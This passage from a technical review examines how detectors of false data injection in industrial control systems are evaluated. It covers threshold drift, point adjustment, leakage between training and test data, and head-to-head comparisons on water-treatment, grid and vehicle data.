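*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) proves limits on false alarms and missed attacks for a detector called AD-CPS. The detector compares each new measurement with a weighted average of recent ones and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The proofs cover linear systems in which extreme noise is no more common than under a bell curve. The defender needs to know an upper limit on the size of the noise, but not its exact distribution.

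The false-alarm guarantee applies to an unaltered measurement that follows two other unaltered ones. Without this condition, the after-effects of an attack could trigger an alarm on an unaltered measurement. The guarantee also requires the plant to settle by itself after a disturbance, since a plant that swings widely in normal operation produces more false alarms.

The limit on missed attacks applies only if the attack's combined effect exceeds the threshold by a specified margin. Das and colleagues say they don't examine stealthy attackers who stay within the threshold and still cause serious damage. Urbina and colleagues' curves measure those attackers, so a detector could meet both of AD-CPS's guarantees and still have a poor curve.

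The threshold in the proofs is also very conservative, because its formula contains a constant factor of more than 80. It grows slowly with √ln(1/δ), where δ is the error probability the defender chooses, so reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold by only about 22%. Das and colleagues multiply the theoretical threshold by a tuning factor, which they choose by counting false alarms in normal operation. If the tuning lowers the threshold, the proven limit on false alarms no longer applies.

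They compared AD-CPS with a CUSUM-based detector on a simulated pendulum that a moving cart keeps upright. The detection rate is the number of alarms during the attack divided by its length:

| Run | AD-CPS, detection rate | AD-CPS, false-positive rate | CUSUM, detection rate | CUSUM, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.0% | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.8% | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.0% | 0.39 | 2.8% |

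AD-CPS flagged far more of the attack with fewer false alarms. But CUSUM is built to raise its first alarm as soon as possible, as Das and colleagues point out, and the comparison doesn't report the delay. A CUSUM detector that restarts after each alarm can't flag every attacked reading. In the earlier example with a shift of 1.0 and an allowance of 0.5, it would catch the attack within ten seconds on average, but its recall would be only about 10% because it would raise one alarm about every ten readings. The table is good evidence that AD-CPS better marks how long this kind of attack lasts, but it doesn't show which detector would warn an operator first.

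The experiment also used a different version of AD-CPS from the one in the proofs. It scored residuals over 20 steps because the simulated sensors were noisy, whereas the proofs assume the detector can observe the plant's state directly.

### When normal changes

A threshold chosen from old data can cause false alarms when the plant changes. Suppose a technician replaces the tank's level sensor and the new one reads five centimetres higher. Every residual is then about five centimetres, so a threshold of three centimetres flags nearly every normal reading. *DAICS* (2020) found this kind of concept drift in SWaT, where the normal behaviour of some devices differs between the training and test recordings. Earlier researchers had adjusted their detectors' settings or left out the affected devices, whereas DAICS updates its model as the plant changes.

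Drift also caused the false alarms mentioned earlier, when four of the five detectors that Shi and colleagues tested on SWaT flagged 78% to 80% of later normal readings. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the normal training scores, so they should have flagged about 1%. The fifth detector, GeCo, flagged 1.3%. The study doesn't identify what changed in the plant, but the difference between GeCo and the others shows that a detector's design affects how many false alarms a given change causes.

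The four unstable detectors also flagged 93% to 95% of attacked readings, but this recall is misleading without the false-positive rate. With about 12% of the readings under attack, a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 80% give a precision of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for flagging readings at random.

Shi and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps the score and takes the 99th percentile of a moving 12-hour window as the threshold. The other also recalculates the reference (the average and spread of normal residuals) from a similar window, and pauses these recalculations for a while when alarms are frequent. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate:

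| Detector on SWaT | Fixed threshold | Moving threshold | Moving threshold and updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

A new threshold was enough for NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the process with a statistical filter. GDN and FuSAGNet did better with a new reference as well. Both changes harmed GeCo, whose fixed threshold had worked, by removing most of its recall. TranAD flagged attacked readings less often than normal ones under the moving threshold, so its low false-positive rate does not indicate success.

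Updating the reference changes the scores themselves, so it can change how readings rank and therefore the area under the ROC curve. On WADI, GDN's scores for normal readings rose abruptly during the recording and stayed high. A new reference removed that offset, and the area rose by 0.34. The area rose by 0.32 for FuSAGNet and by 0.20 for TranAD.

One attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours, long enough to fill most of a 12-hour window, and accounts for roughly 70% of the attacked readings in this comparison. Suppose an attack adds ten centimetres to the tank's residual and covers nine of the window's 12 hours. The average residual in the reference is then 7.5 centimetres, so an attacked reading differs from it by 2.5 centimetres and a normal reading by 7.5. The update therefore makes normal readings look more anomalous than attacked ones, which probably explains much of the 0.37 fall in GeCo's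 area.

Whether an update helps therefore depends on whether the old reference is still valid and on what the new window contains. Shi and colleagues tested a simple check that needs no attack labels. For each hour of the recording, it divides the typical score by the value expected if the old reference still held. A median ratio above 10 is a signal to update the reference, and one below 3 is a signal to keep it.

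The check gave a clear result for or against updating in all 15 combinations of detector and dataset. Updating lowered the area in all eight combinations where the result was against it. In the other seven, it raised the area in four and lowered it slightly in three. Updating only where the result favored it gave an average area of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating.

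The check used the whole recording, including parts an operator would not yet have seen. A long attack can also raise the typical score, so a high value doesn't prove that the plant has drifted. The rule worked poorly on a batch distillation plant with short recordings of process faults. The check recommended updating for 17 of these recordings, but updating improved only five and made eight worse.

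A threshold may miss its target false-positive rate even without a large drift. On HAI, where the check showed no need for an update, Shi and colleagues scored the same GDN residuals in two ways and set both thresholds for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. GDN's usual score, based on the sensor with the largest deviation, had a false-positive rate of 0.51% and caught 38% of attacked readings. The score that accounts for how residuals vary together caught 72%, but its false-positive rate was 2.2%. It was still the better score, since its recall was also higher when the researchers compared both at a false-positive rate of 1%. But a plant that adopted it would have to reset the threshold on recent normal data to get its planned false-alarm rate.

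## Why can published scores mislead?

A detector's score depends partly on how its testers counted detected attacks, where they set the threshold, how they divided the recording and how many runs they tried. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives an example in which a recording contains one long anomaly and a detector raises two short alarms, one inside the anomaly and one outside it. The detector's F1 is 0.17 when each reading is counted separately, but 0.95 under point adjustment, a popular way of counting.

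### One lucky hit, a whole attack

Point adjustment credits a detector with every reading in an attack if it flags any one of them. Xu and colleagues proposed the rule in 2018 for monitoring web applications. Their reasoning was sensible, since staff need only one alert to start investigating. But a single correct flag can then count as thousands of readings, while a false alarm still counts as one.

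Suppose a program ignores the sensors and flags a random share *q* of all readings. The probability that it flags an attack of *L* readings at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*.

A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reading in an attack that spans 100 readings, and a 99.996% chance if the attack spans 1,000.

WADI's 15 attacks last about 11 minutes each, or 9,980 seconds in total, in a test recording of 172,801 seconds. If all of them had the average length, the random program would score as follows:

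| | Counted reading by reading | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked readings credited | 100 | about 9,970 |
| False alarms | 1,628 | 1,628 |
| Precision | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) made this problem widely known in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. In their tests, random scores beat most of the leading detectors of the time under point adjustment. Across published results and three trivial baselines they added, the correlation between adjusted and plain F1 scores was −0.59 on SWaT and 0.41 on WADI, so a high adjusted score did not reliably indicate a high plain one.

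Kim and colleagues also tested a neural network that reconstructs its input, leaving its random starting weights untrained, and got a plain F1 comparable to that of the published detectors. Such a network outputs values close to zero, so its reconstruction error is about the size of the input. An attack that pushes a sensor far above its usual value therefore gets a high anomaly score, even though the network has learned nothing. They recommended the untrained network as a baseline that a new detector should beat.

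Practice has only partly changed. The detector paper *DARTs* (December 2025) point-adjusts all its results on SWaT and WADI. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports both plain and adjusted F1, while *PhaseNet++* and Shi and colleagues do not use the adjustment.

### The replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which applies point adjustment to an attack only if the detector has flagged more than K% of it. With K at 0 this is ordinary point adjustment, and with K at 100 it is plain F1. Researchers can avoid choosing K by averaging the score over all values from 0 to 100. However, two versions of PA%K are in use. If K is 20 and a detector flags 15 readings of a 100-reading attack, the original version keeps those 15 hits, while the version in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* removes them.

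Other replacements change what counts as a match:

- Range-based precision and recall compare whole stretches of alarms with whole attacks. Weights set the credit for touching an attack, covering more of it or reaching it early.
- Affiliation scores measure how close in time the alarms are to an attack, so a near miss earns partial credit.
- Volume under the surface (VUS) puts a buffer around each labelled attack, calculates the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve, and averages it over many buffer widths. The two versions are VUS-ROC and VUS-PR.
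- Event-level counts give the number of attacks with at least one alarm and the number of separate false alarms.

A composite F-score keeps the sensible part of point adjustment, which is that one alert is enough to detect an attack, but doesn't count the rest of the attack's readings as correctly flagged. It is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks detected and the unadjusted precision. The random program on WADI would score 0.11, the same as a detector that always raises an alarm.

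### Reporting the best of several runs

Most of the evidence that these replacement measures are robust came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, independently tested 11 of them in July, along with ordinary point-adjusted F1 for comparison. The tests mainly used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with a single anomaly. Lyu generated scores that contained no information about the anomaly, such as noise or a random walk, and compared them with the best of six real detectors. A measure failed on a series if one of these uninformative scores achieved at least 90% of the best detector's result.

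On a single random run, no replacement was fooled on more than 11% of the series. Lyu then kept only the best of several random runs, which is what researchers do when they train a network from several random starting points and report the highest score. The table shows the share of series on which each measure was fooled:

| Measure | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
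| ROC area | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With 41 runs, random scores produced misleading results under point-adjusted F1 on about 76% of the series, and affiliation F1, which was meant to improve on it, did worse. Affiliation F1 is very lenient, giving a nearly perfect score to a detector whose alarms missed the anomaly by four times the anomaly's length, and 0.68 to a typical random score.

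The ROC measures fail for a different reason. A random walk drifts slowly up and down, and with luck one of its peaks coincides with the anomaly. In a series of 30,000 readings with one anomaly 100 readings long, the ROC area is about 0.95 if the anomalous readings are spread evenly through the top 10% of the ranking. But that top 10% contains 3,000 readings, so precision is only about 3%. Repeated tries can fairly easily produce a high ROC area by luck, whereas a high precision-recall area would require the anomalous readings to rank at the very top.

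The precision-recall measures have limited resistance. With 41 runs, VUS-PR, PA%K and range-based F1 each failed on 25% to 35% of the series in NAB, one of five further collections. An older measure related to VUS-PR also appeared to fail on the UCR data, but only because it gave real detectors scores as poor as the random ones.

Lyu's data were general time series, including recordings from servers and spacecraft, and none came from SWaT, WADI or another industrial control system, so the results may not carry over exactly. SWaT has dozens of attacks, and one chance peak in the score can't cover them all, which should make its ROC areas harder to inflate. But 12% of its test readings are under attack, so a random score starts from a precision-recall area of about 0.12 instead of almost zero.

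Reporting the best of several runs also inflates the scores of real detectors. If a network's F1 averages 0.70 across runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of ten runs will average about 0.75, which is higher than the score of a detector that gets 0.73 every time. Lyu recommends reporting single-run scores or stating the number of runs, and preferring precision-recall measures.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

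Many papers report the highest F1 that a detector reaches at any threshold on the test recording. Plant operators can't choose a threshold this way, because it requires the attack labels. Even a useless detector gets an F1 of at least 0.22 on SWaT by this method, because one of the available thresholds flags everything.

The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025) shows how much a detector's score can depend on the choice of operating point. It lists GAN-AD three times. On SWaT, the version with the best F1 has an F1 of 0.77, and the version with the best precision has 0.70. The version with the best recall has an F1 of 0.22, which is no better than flagging every reading.

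The same review reports an F1 of 0.81 for GDN on SWaT. In Shi and colleagues' test, GDN's F1 works out to about 0.24 with the fixed threshold, which flagged most normal readings. They also calculated the anomaly score in their own way, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

A rule for setting thresholds can be unfair even if it uses no labels. One common rule sets the threshold at the average score plus a few standard deviations. Sørbø and Ruocco point out that the result then depends on whether a detector reports absolute or squared error, even though both rank the readings the same way. If one sensor's errors are normally distributed and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, the false-positive rate is 0.9% for the absolute error and 2.2% for the squared error. Setting every detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on separate data from normal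 operation avoids this problem. Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, choose thresholds on validation data and then keep them fixed, arguing that nobody can recalibrate a detector at the moment a sensor fails.

### Shuffled recordings

In many fields, researchers shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, as Ozbek and colleagues did for most of their detectors. In a continuous recording, neighbouring readings are almost identical. If 80% of the readings are randomly assigned to training, about 96% of test readings will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

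Leakage between training and test data most helps a detector trained on labelled attacks, because about 800 readings of a 1,000-second attack go into training and the detector only has to recognise the rest. A detector trained on normal data also benefits, because it has learned from every hour of the recording. The test therefore can't show whether it would raise false alarms after the plant changes. Kampourakis and colleagues cite experiments in which such leakage substantially raised F1 and ROC area, with larger increases for longer input windows.

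Splitting the recording by date removes most of this problem. Data can still leak if the researchers rescale the sensor readings with averages from the whole recording, or if windows overlap across the split. Two windows of 40 readings that start one second apart share 39 of them, so a clean split needs a gap of at least one window between training and test data.

Windows can also change how common attacks are. By default, Zhevnenko and colleagues count a window as attacked if any part of it overlaps an attack. With windows of 100 readings that advance one reading at a time, a 60-second attack produces 159 attacked windows. *PhaseNet++* uses non-overlapping windows, but its SWaT test set is built from 2,080 normal windows and 546 attacked ones. This raises the share of attacks in the test from 12% to 21%, and the F1 of a detector that flags everything from 0.22 to 0.34.

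### Long attacks and blurred edges

A few long attacks can largely determine a detector's F1 score. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a detector with no false alarms that caught only SWaT's ten-hour attack would have an F1 of about 0.82, while one that missed this attack but caught every reading of all the others, also with no false alarms, would have an F1 of about 0.46.

This may explain a pattern in Abshari and Sridhar's table. Six of its SWaT entries have precision above 0.98 and recall between 0.66 and 0.70. Detectors that caught the long attack and little else would produce such figures, though the table doesn't show which attacks each detector caught. Event-level counts remove the imbalance by giving a ten-hour attack the same weight as a two-minute one, which isn't always appropriate.

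A plant's slow recovery after an attack can also distort scores. Suppose an intruder overfills the water tank for ten minutes, and the level then takes 20 minutes to return to normal. The labels change back to "normal" as soon as the intruder stops. If the detector is scored every second, one that correctly reports an abnormal level throughout gets 600 hits and 1,200 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. A detector that stops alerting when the labels change gets a perfect score, even though the tank is still too full.

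Labels can also start too late. Kampourakis and colleagues describe attack windows that open after the process has begun to drift, so an early warning counts as a false alarm. Buffers such as those in VUS make scoring more lenient at both ends of a window, but they also raise the results of random detectors. In Lyu's test, a typical random score had a VUS-ROC of 0.60 and an ordinary ROC area of 0.50. A simpler remedy is to exclude a stated interval around each attack from scoring, using the same interval for every detector.

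### What the recordings can support

In Kampourakis and colleagues' review, published in August 2026, 13 of the 83 datasets (15.7%) come from real operations, and by the review's classification, none of them records an attack on a working industrial process. Nine contain traffic from internet-connected devices, including decoys set up to attract intruders. The other four come from energy management and buildings, and the review lists no attack tactics for them.

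The collections came from 18 earlier studies, most of them surveys. Kampourakis and colleagues checked how well each one dealt with the details of evaluation:

| Detail | Well reported | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the data were divided | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| How thresholds were set | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| What each label refers to | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Tests on more than one dataset | 3 | 4 | 11 |
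| Information needed to repeat the work | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Streaming evaluation | 0 | 0 | 18 |

In a streaming evaluation, the detector receives readings one at a time, as it would in a plant, and can't use later ones. Such a test shows whether the detector keeps up with the readings, how well its threshold works as the plant changes and how many alarms the staff would receive. None of the 18 studies reports one, but that doesn't prove that nobody has run one, because these studies mostly summarise other people's work. Aoudi and colleagues' 75 days in a paper factory count at least partly as such a test. Still, a reader who relied on these surveys would learn almost nothing about how detectors behave in continuous use.

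Abshari and Sridhar's table lists seven F1 scores above 0.9 on SWaT, the highest being 0.997, and five on WADI, the highest being 0.999. It doesn't show which of these scores use point adjustment or how the original researchers set their thresholds. With point adjustment, the random program described earlier would rank among the top five on WADI. The table also contains errors. For example, the top detector on SWaT has a precision of 0.9931 and a recall of 0.9971, which give an F1 of 0.9951, not the 0.9971 listed.

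Abshari and Sridhar attribute the differences to the detectors' designs, such as whether they model relations between sensors. Design may explain part of this, but when a table mixes unknown scoring rules, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or more lenient scoring. A score of 0.99 in such a table is weak evidence that a detector would work well in a plant.

### Simpler measures or stricter ones?

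In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) argue for stricter measures and define nine properties that a good one should have. For example, it should score a detector that catches an attack higher than one that misses it, an early alarm higher than a late one, and one alarm per attack higher than several. They proved that none of the 37 existing measures they examined has all nine properties. Plain F1 and point-adjusted F1 have three each.

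Their own measure, LARM, has all nine. For *M* attacks it is

LARM = (1/*M*) Σ (1 + α)/2^*k* − 2*F* − Σ β.

The first sum covers the detected attacks, and *k* is the number of separate alarms within each one. The term α is between 0 and 1 and grows as the detector flags more of the attack, especially its early part. *F* is the number of separate false alarms. The last sum covers the normal periods. Its term β is also between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of readings wrongly flagged.

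LARM penalizes false alarms so heavily that few plant operators would agree with how it ranks some detectors. The first sum, divided by *M*, is always less than 1, and a single false alarm subtracts 2. A detector that catches every attack but raises one false alarm therefore scores below zero, which is worse than the zero given to a detector that never raises an alarm.

The advanced version, ALARM, adds a tolerance *t*, the number of false alarms that one detected attack offsets. Its main terms are the number of attacks detected, minus the number of false alarms divided by *t*. Suppose one detector catches 30 attacks with 20 false alarms and another catches 34 with 60. At the default tolerance of 2, the first scores about 20 and the second about 4. At a tolerance of 10, both score about 28, and above that the second scores higher. Unlike F1, ALARM makes the operator's preference explicit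 through the tolerance.

ALARM also has separate rules for alarms that extend beyond a labelled attack. An alarm that continues after the labelled end receives half the penalty of an ordinary false alarm, which is reasonable when, for example, a tank drains slowly after an attack. One that begins before the labelled start receives one and a half times the ordinary penalty, because staff who find nothing wrong yet might dismiss it. This larger penalty assumes the labels are correct, as Wagner and colleagues state, and would apply to real early warnings wherever the labels start late. ALARM scores also increase with the number of attacks in the recording, so scores from two plants aren't comparable.

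Simpler measures are easier to check and understand. Kim and colleagues still recommend reporting plain F1 beside a baseline. They offer PA%K as a supplement because plain F1 can penalize detectors too heavily for missing attacked readings that look normal. An engineer can act on "28 of 36 attacks detected, two false alarms a day" without learning a formula. These counts don't produce a single ranking, but any such ranking depends on someone's judgment of how serious a missed attack is, and the counts let each plant make that judgment itself.

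The effect of the choice of measure depends on how different the detectors are. Wagner and colleagues ranked 16 artificial detectors with a wide range of measures, and no two measures agreed. Lyu found broad agreement across six real detectors, with an average rank correlation of 0.68, but the replacement measures still disagreed about which detector was best on 84% of the series. Claims that a detector is the best are therefore less reliable than claims that it is good.

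### What a comparison has to state

A reader can interpret a published score, and set it beside another, only if the paper gives:

- the recording and its version, the number of attacks, their lengths and the share of readings under attack;
- how the researchers divided the data, with dates, and any gap between training and test data;
- whether they scored readings, windows or whole attacks, and what they did with alarms just before and after an attack;
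- the rule for the threshold and the data they used to set it;
- any point adjustment, or the settings of its replacement, such as K, the buffer width or the tolerance;
- the number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best;
- the scores of a random detector, one that always alarms and an untrained network under the same rules;
- the number of attacks detected, the false alarms per day and the delay before the first alarm.

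For example, a readable result might be: "We trained on the first six normal days, set the threshold on the seventh for two false alarms a day, and tested on the next four days. Averaged over ten runs, the detector caught 28 of 36 attacks, with a median delay of four minutes and five false alarms a day." An operator could see from the rise in daily false alarms, from two to five, that the plant had changed or the threshold was too optimistic. An F1 score alone would not show that rise.

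## Which detectors do best in direct comparisons?

Because scoring rules differ so much between papers, the best evidence comes from studies that run several detectors on the same data under the same rules. No detector does best in all of them, and the same detector can be among the best in one study and worse than guessing in another. Detectors that check measurements against one another, or against the physics of the plant, do best when each false reading looks plausible by itself. On the public water-treatment recordings, very simple detectors often do about as well as neural networks.

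### Perfect recall from constant alarms

Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Data4Cyber*, compared twelve detectors on a laboratory electricity grid with a solar inverter, a battery and two adjustable loads. They recorded one normal run and six runs with attacks, each about 30 minutes long, at one reading per second. The attacks included unauthorised commands, false meter readings and false electricity prices. Every detector received the same eight values: five power measurements, two figures for the battery's charge, and the price.

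Seven detectors learned only from the normal run and were also calibrated on it. Five of these are simple statistical checks, such as a permitted range for each value. The other two are an isolation forest and GeCo, the detector with a learned process model. The remaining five detectors are classifiers trained on labelled attacks and tested on separate blocks of time.

| Detector | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
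|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax (range check) | Normal run | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.620 | 0.471 |
| Histogram | Normal run | 0.703 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.640 |
| SteadyTime | Normal run | 0.703 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.640 |
| ExistsIDS | Normal run | 0.706 | 0.999 | 0.827 | 0.630 |
| DecimalPlaces | Normal run | 0.753 | 0.208 | 0.327 | 0.103 |
| Isolation forest | Normal run | 0.846 | 0.369 | 0.514 | 0.101 |
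| GeCo | Normal run | 0.876 | 0.522 | 0.654 | 0.111 |
| Decision tree | Labelled attacks | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.686 | 0.918 |
| Random forest | Labelled attacks | 0.746 | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.858 |
| Extra trees | Labelled attacks | 0.690 | 0.613 | 0.649 | 0.873 |
| Naive Bayes | Labelled attacks | 0.839 | 0.789 | 0.813 | 0.481 |
| Support vector machine | Labelled attacks | 0.726 | 0.824 | 0.772 | 0.985 |

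The three detectors with the highest F1 flagged nearly every attacked reading, but they also flagged 63% to 64% of the normal ones. Sen and colleagues call this alarm saturation. The normal run was in both the training and test data, and if all seven runs are equally long, it supplies about 36% of the normal readings. A detector that raised an alarm at every moment except during that run would have perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 64%. Histogram and SteadyTime have exactly these figures, so they probably classified little as normal beyond the run they were trained on.

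The problem is hard to see from F1 because about 60% of the readings were under attack. A detector that always raised an alarm would therefore have an F1 of 0.75, well above GeCo's 0.65.

GeCo did best among three detectors with similar false-positive rates. GeCo, the isolation forest and DecimalPlaces each flagged 10% to 11% of normal readings, but GeCo caught 52% of the attacked readings, compared with 37% for the isolation forest and 21% for DecimalPlaces. This is probably because GeCo checks how values depend on one another. For example, the control system receives one figure for the battery's charge from the battery itself and another from a program that calculates it from meter readings. False meter readings make the two figures diverge while each stays within its usual range. A range check on either figure would miss this, but a detector that has learned how the two normally relate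 can catch it.

The study doesn't report scores for each attack, so it isn't clear which ones GeCo caught. The false prices were probably the hardest to detect, because the battery responds to them correctly and most of the electrical measurements look ordinary. GeCo is also far from ready for a control room, because its 11% false-positive rate means about 400 wrongly flagged readings an hour. The rate could be as high as 17% outside the run that GeCo trained on.

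### Classifiers in time order

The five classifiers did worse than their F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.81 suggest. Their precision, recall and false-positive rates imply that about 76% of the test readings were attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have had an F1 of 0.86, higher than any of the five. Four of them flagged a larger share of normal readings than of attacked ones. The classifiers had looked much better when Sen and colleagues interleaved training and test readings, which is a form of leakage.

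In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), Hoque, Sharif and colleagues measured the same effect for five kinds of classifier. Their main dataset pairs network traffic with electrical measurements from a smart grid. It has 1,529 half-second windows in six classes: normal operation, false data injection and four kinds of computer intrusion. The classifiers choose the most likely class, so there is no alarm threshold. The score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

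One test shuffled the windows. The other trained each classifier on all the data before a cut-off time and tested it on the period just after, and repeated this for eight cut-offs.

| Classifier | Shuffled | In time order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network using five successive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
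| Neural network using one window | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The network that uses five windows came first in the shuffled test and third in time order. Shuffling could help it most, because its input could overlap with windows from its training data. In time order, the top four detectors scored within 0.03 of each other, while the random forest's score varied between cut-offs with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the test doesn't show which of them is best. On the last quarter of each recording, the random forest's score fell to 0.80.

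Even the time-ordered scores are probably too high. Each class comes from a separate recording, so a classifier can learn to recognise the recording instead of the attack. The random forest relied most on the number of packets and their total length, which could easily differ between recordings for reasons unrelated to an attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound.

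### What each kind of data can reveal

A better classifier can't make up for information missing from its inputs. Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol for controlling electricity grids. The detector used only packet headers, which contain the sender, timing and message type but not the measured values. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it caught 98% of the two-minute windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages. It caught between 11% and 35% of the windows in which the attacker mainly changed values, because it could detect those changes only through side effects in the traffic.

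They then simulated a grid with 14 connection points and gave a detector network features, physical measurements or both. They set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% and measured about 6%. The table shows recall:

| Detector's input | Abnormal message traffic | Crudely altered values | Stealthy altered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Physical residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
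| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A recall of 6% at a false-positive rate of 6% is no better than guessing. Using both inputs gave the detector the strengths of each, but didn't help against the stealthy values, which leave the grid's residual unchanged. This experiment simulated the network side, so its perfect score for abnormal traffic is less informative than the result from real traffic.

### Detectors facing imitations of normal data

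In two studies from late 2026, researchers generated false readings that imitate normal data and tested existing detectors on them. In both studies, detectors that compare several measurements had an advantage, but it was still limited.

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tested five vehicle detectors on a simulated electric car, each set to a 1% false-positive rate. All five caught 93% to 98% of readings with random noise added. When the false readings imitated normal ones, the two detectors that monitored only the falsified channel caught 0.1%, less than the 1% of normal readings they were expected to flag. The three that monitored several channels caught 23%, 24% and 28%. The car responded physically to the false readings, and its movement appeared in other channels.

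Two of the three multi-channel detectors were trained on labelled examples of this attack and caught 23% and 28%, while the third, trained only on normal data, caught 24%. Labelled examples therefore brought little benefit, but the detectors also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compared ten detectors on a simulated grid with 300 connection points, using a year of real hourly demand. The detectors trained on equal numbers of normal and attacked examples, including all eight kinds of attack in the test. Their thresholds were set on separate validation data to target a 5% false-positive rate.

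Seven of the detectors are graph neural networks, which represent the grid as points joined by lines. Three of these are "physics-informed", meaning that they also receive measures of how well the readings satisfy the laws of power flow. The table gives the share of attacked hours that each detector missed, averaged over four levels of attacker access:

| Detector | Missed, all eight attacks | Missed, newest attack |
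|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer, physics-informed | 10.8% | 73.8% |
| GDN, physics-informed | 11.1% | 74.7% |
| Graph convolutional network, physics-informed | 14.1% | 81.5% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 30.4% | 89.8% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 31.1% | 87.9% |
| Graph transformer | 35.1% | 83.0% |
| Random forest | 37.9% | 94.3% |
| Graph attention network | 38.8% | 86.4% |
| GDN | 42.5% | 84.7% |
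| Graph convolutional network | 43.3% | 86.8% |

The physical checks mattered more than the type of network. Adding them to the graph transformer cut the share of missed attacks from 35% to 11%, and the other two networks improved by similar amounts. Without the checks, every graph network did worse than boosted trees, a much simpler method that does not use the layout of the grid.

The averages look good partly because several of the older attacks are easy to catch. On the newest one, the best detector missed 74% of attacked hours, and the random forest did no better than flagging about 6% of hours at random. A real grid operator would also lack examples of the attacks to train on, so these results may overstate how well the detectors would catch previously unseen attacks.

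### When the false values change slowly

A detector that tracks the grid over time can use evidence that a single set of readings does not contain. Hoque and colleagues compared two such detectors in simulations of grids with 14 and 118 connection points, against stealthy false values that changed gradually. The first forecasts the next estimate of the grid's state from its recent trend and adds up the forecast errors with CUSUM. The second applies a low-rank method to the estimates and also accumulates evidence. A third detector uses whichever of these two signals is stronger.

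All three detectors caught every attack when the values changed quickly. The table shows the two slowest speeds, with 50 trials for each:

| Grid | Speed | Trend forecast | Low-rank method | Stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | Second slowest | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 points | Slowest | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 118 points | Second slowest | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 118 points | Slowest | 14% | 48% | 40% |

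The forecast fails because it learns from the same estimates that the attacker is shifting. After a while, it predicts the false drift as part of the current trend, so little error accumulates. The low-rank method depends on the total size of the false change instead of its speed. On the larger grid, 1.1% of normal recordings set it off, compared with 6.7% for the forecast, so extra false alarms don't explain its advantage.

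The low-rank method had a perfect record on the small grid but missed some attacks on the large one. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the slowest changes may not have become large enough to detect before each 40-step recording ended, but they haven't tested this explanation on the large grid. Longer recordings might reveal some of the missed attacks. The simulated demand was also artificial, and a coordinated change that follows the grid's normal patterns of variation could still escape detection.

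Cross-validation on normal data, which tests each choice on recordings left out of the fit, selected six of 27 directions for the low-rank method on the small grid and eight of 235 on the large one. Keeping enough directions to explain 99.9% of the variance would have required 20 and 165, and on the large grid this made the false-alarm rate unreliable.

### A digital twin against neural networks

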